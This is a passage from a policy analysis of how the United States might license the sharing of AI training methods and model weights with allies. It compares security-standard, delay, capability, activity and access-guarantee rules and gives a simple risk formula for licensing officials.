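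A security rule would instead restrict sharing based on how well the partner can protect what it receives. The 2025 rule on model weights, since deleted, would have allowed developers to store the most advanced American weights abroad only under strict security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Domestically, a June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their plans for protecting weights, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. A published plan is weaker than a standard because the company chooses how much protection to promise.

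RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of security that licences could use. Each level is based on the attackers a developer could probably stop, from amateurs at the first to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at the fifth. A licence could require the third level, which covers criminal gangs and insiders, for a released model's weights, and a higher level for unreleased weights. The same standard should apply to the developer's own sites, since a thief will choose the weakest one. RAND thought that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach the top level, and few allied companies could therefore reach it alone.

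Security standards help most with the joint training run, where copies of the weights exist before anyone knows how capable the model will be. They do little about the exchange of engineers, because the partner gains whatever its staff are taught, however good its security is.

### Sharing after a delay

Under a delay rule, the developer could teach partners a method once the method reached a certain age. Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait is meant to slow development inside a company, but a similar rule could apply to partners.

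| Age of the newest method the partner may learn | Partner's share of the leader's effective computing power |
|---|---|
| No delay | 10% |
| 3 months | 5.6% |
| 6 months | 3.2% |
| 8 months | 2.2%, the same as with no deal |

A six-month delay would still put the partner about 1.5 times ahead of where it would be alone. It would also limit the damage from leaks, because a rival eight months behind would gain at most two months even if the partner passed everything on to it. The delay should run from the day the developer first used the method in a main training run, which its records would show. Counting from the model's release would make the wait much longer, since developers sometimes hold models back for months.

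Delay works well for documents, code and finished weights. It is harder to apply to people, because an engineer working alongside the developer's staff will hear about current experiments. The developer would have to keep visitors with a team that works only on older methods, which would keep good researchers from newer work. And some of what visitors learn, such as how to judge a doubtful result, doesn't go out of date in six months.

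### Guarantees of access

All these rules limit what a partner may receive, whereas Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate promises about the access they will keep. They compare these promises to security-of-supply agreements in energy and defence, and list four parts: published criteria for restricting access, prior consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the supplier breaks its promises. They also advise producer governments to preserve access for allied cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure when they restrict everyone else.

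Under such an agreement, British testers could have kept working on Mythos 5 in June. The United States would lose little, since testers learn little about building models from hosted access. It would lose some freedom to act quickly, so the agreement would need an exception for emergencies, but too broad an exception would make the agreement worthless.

Allies may not believe the promise. Woodward and Rogoyski think the credibility problem is worse for AI than it was for GPS, because private firms own the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors. They therefore advise governments to keep the weights of an open model and enough chips at home to run it, and to practise switching to it. They estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A June 2026 memorandum similarly directs American national-security agencies to use several suppliers and keep control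 of their own systems.

An American developer could strengthen its promise by giving the ally the weights of an older model. If the model were eight months old, the ally could probably already download one nearly as good, so the developer would give away little that rivals lacked.

### Few controls or tight ones

Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world. They argue that three years of chip controls didn't produce a lasting gap. Chinese developers responded by building cheaper models and giving them away, and Singapore's national model and the Emirates' K2-Think now build on Alibaba's Qwen. Every sudden cut-off encourages customers to look elsewhere. More than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, so a ban on foreigners would weaken the laboratories it was meant to protect. Graylin and Rosenwasser would instead regulate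 AI at home, and they doubt that the United States would lose its lead by doing so, since China had put more than 700 models through its own pre-deployment filing by the end of 2025.

The argument for looser controls is convincing for hosted access, which brings in revenue and gives away little know-how, but it is weaker for training recipes. The gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed under chip controls, but it might have narrowed faster without them. The popularity of finished Chinese models is also little evidence of whether the next American method is worth protecting.

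Chatham House shares the doubts about chip controls but doesn't want fewer controls overall. It argues that developers can get around any single control, partly by making their algorithms more efficient. It suggests combining compute thresholds, limits on who can query a model, what they can ask and at what scale, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, all coordinated with allies. But if efficient methods can make up for missing chips, those methods are also worth protecting, and none of the three measures would stop an engineer from explaining such a method to someone else.

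The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, argues for tight controls. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) judges controls by whether they delay China and raise its costs, so some leakage doesn't count as failure. Smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, while a large training run needs steady access to matching hardware for weeks. China's drive for its own chips dates from 2014, before the controls, so lifting them wouldn't end it. FDD also expects Beijing never to allow lasting dependence on American technology, and to use joint ventures to extract know-how from any company it lets in.

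FDD includes model know-how among the points to control, but its evidence is mostly about chips, and the argument about leakage doesn't apply to know-how. Smuggling in one per cent of the chips a developer needs barely helps it, whereas a single leaked copy of a recipe gives it everything in the recipe. A control on know-how therefore has to be tighter than a chip control to achieve the same delay, which is only practical if it covers a small number of recent methods.

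FDD also wants American AI to spread to partners, so the two camps could agree on the first of the four deals. Neither camp says much about an ally that wants to help build the next model.

### The rules applied to the four deals

The table assumes that the partner is an ally, that the exchange covers current training methods, and that BIS returns to its older view that remote use isn't an export.

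| Rule | Hosted access | Test before release | Exchange of engineers | Joint training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law in December 2026 | No licence | No licence, unless BIS sends a letter | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| Stage of development | No licence | Licence | Licence for work on unreleased models only | Licence |
| Activity | No licence | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Measured capability | No licence | No licence | Licence if the methods are required for a model above the threshold | Licence if the model is likely to pass the threshold |
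| Recipient | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Recipient's security | No licence | No licence | No licence, unless weights or code leave the developer | Allowed if every site with the weights meets the standard |
| Six-month delay | Allowed | Allowed only with an exemption for testers | Older methods only | Older recipe only |
| Access guarantee | Protected | Protected if it covers testers | Not covered | Not covered |

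The activity rule comes closest to separating the deals by how much know-how they transfer. The capability rule sorts them similarly, but often too late. Neither rule settles whether to grant the licence, but the other rules can help officials decide. An official could approve the exchange for an ally and refuse it for a rival, limit it to methods at least six months old, and require secure sites before any weights leave the developer.

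### Mistakes in both directions

Officials can block harmless work. The June order blocked such work by foreign customers and staff for up to eighteen days, and a stage rule would block it for every allied tester. The damage often goes unseen because nobody hears about the flaws those testers would have found. An ally that is refused too often may also build on Chinese open-weight models, and the United States would then lose the partner and any influence over what it does.

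Licensing officials can also approve a transfer that they later regret and cannot reverse. This risk justifies caution, but less so for older methods, because wrongly approving one gives up an advantage that was going to expire anyway. However, anything the partner builds or does in the meantime can have effects that outlast that advantage.

Suppose L is the harm from a bad transfer, B is the loss from a wrongful refusal, and p is the chance that the transfer proves harmful. Approval makes sense if p × L is less than (1 − p) × B, or when p is below B/(B + L). If L is nine times B, the official should refuse whenever the risk exceeds 10 per cent. A six-month delay would reduce the partner's gain from eight months of know-how to two. If the harm shrinks in proportion, L falls to 2.25 times B and the official can accept a risk of up to 31 per cent. The real limit would be lower, because older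 methods also make the project less valuable to both sides.

Officials will rarely know p or L precisely, especially for a method the developer has only just begun to test. They can still structure a licence so that early mistakes do less harm. A year's exchange could start with published work and older methods, and move to newer ones only after the partner had passed a security inspection. If BIS renewed the licence every three months, it could stop the exchange before the partner's engineers reached the newest work.
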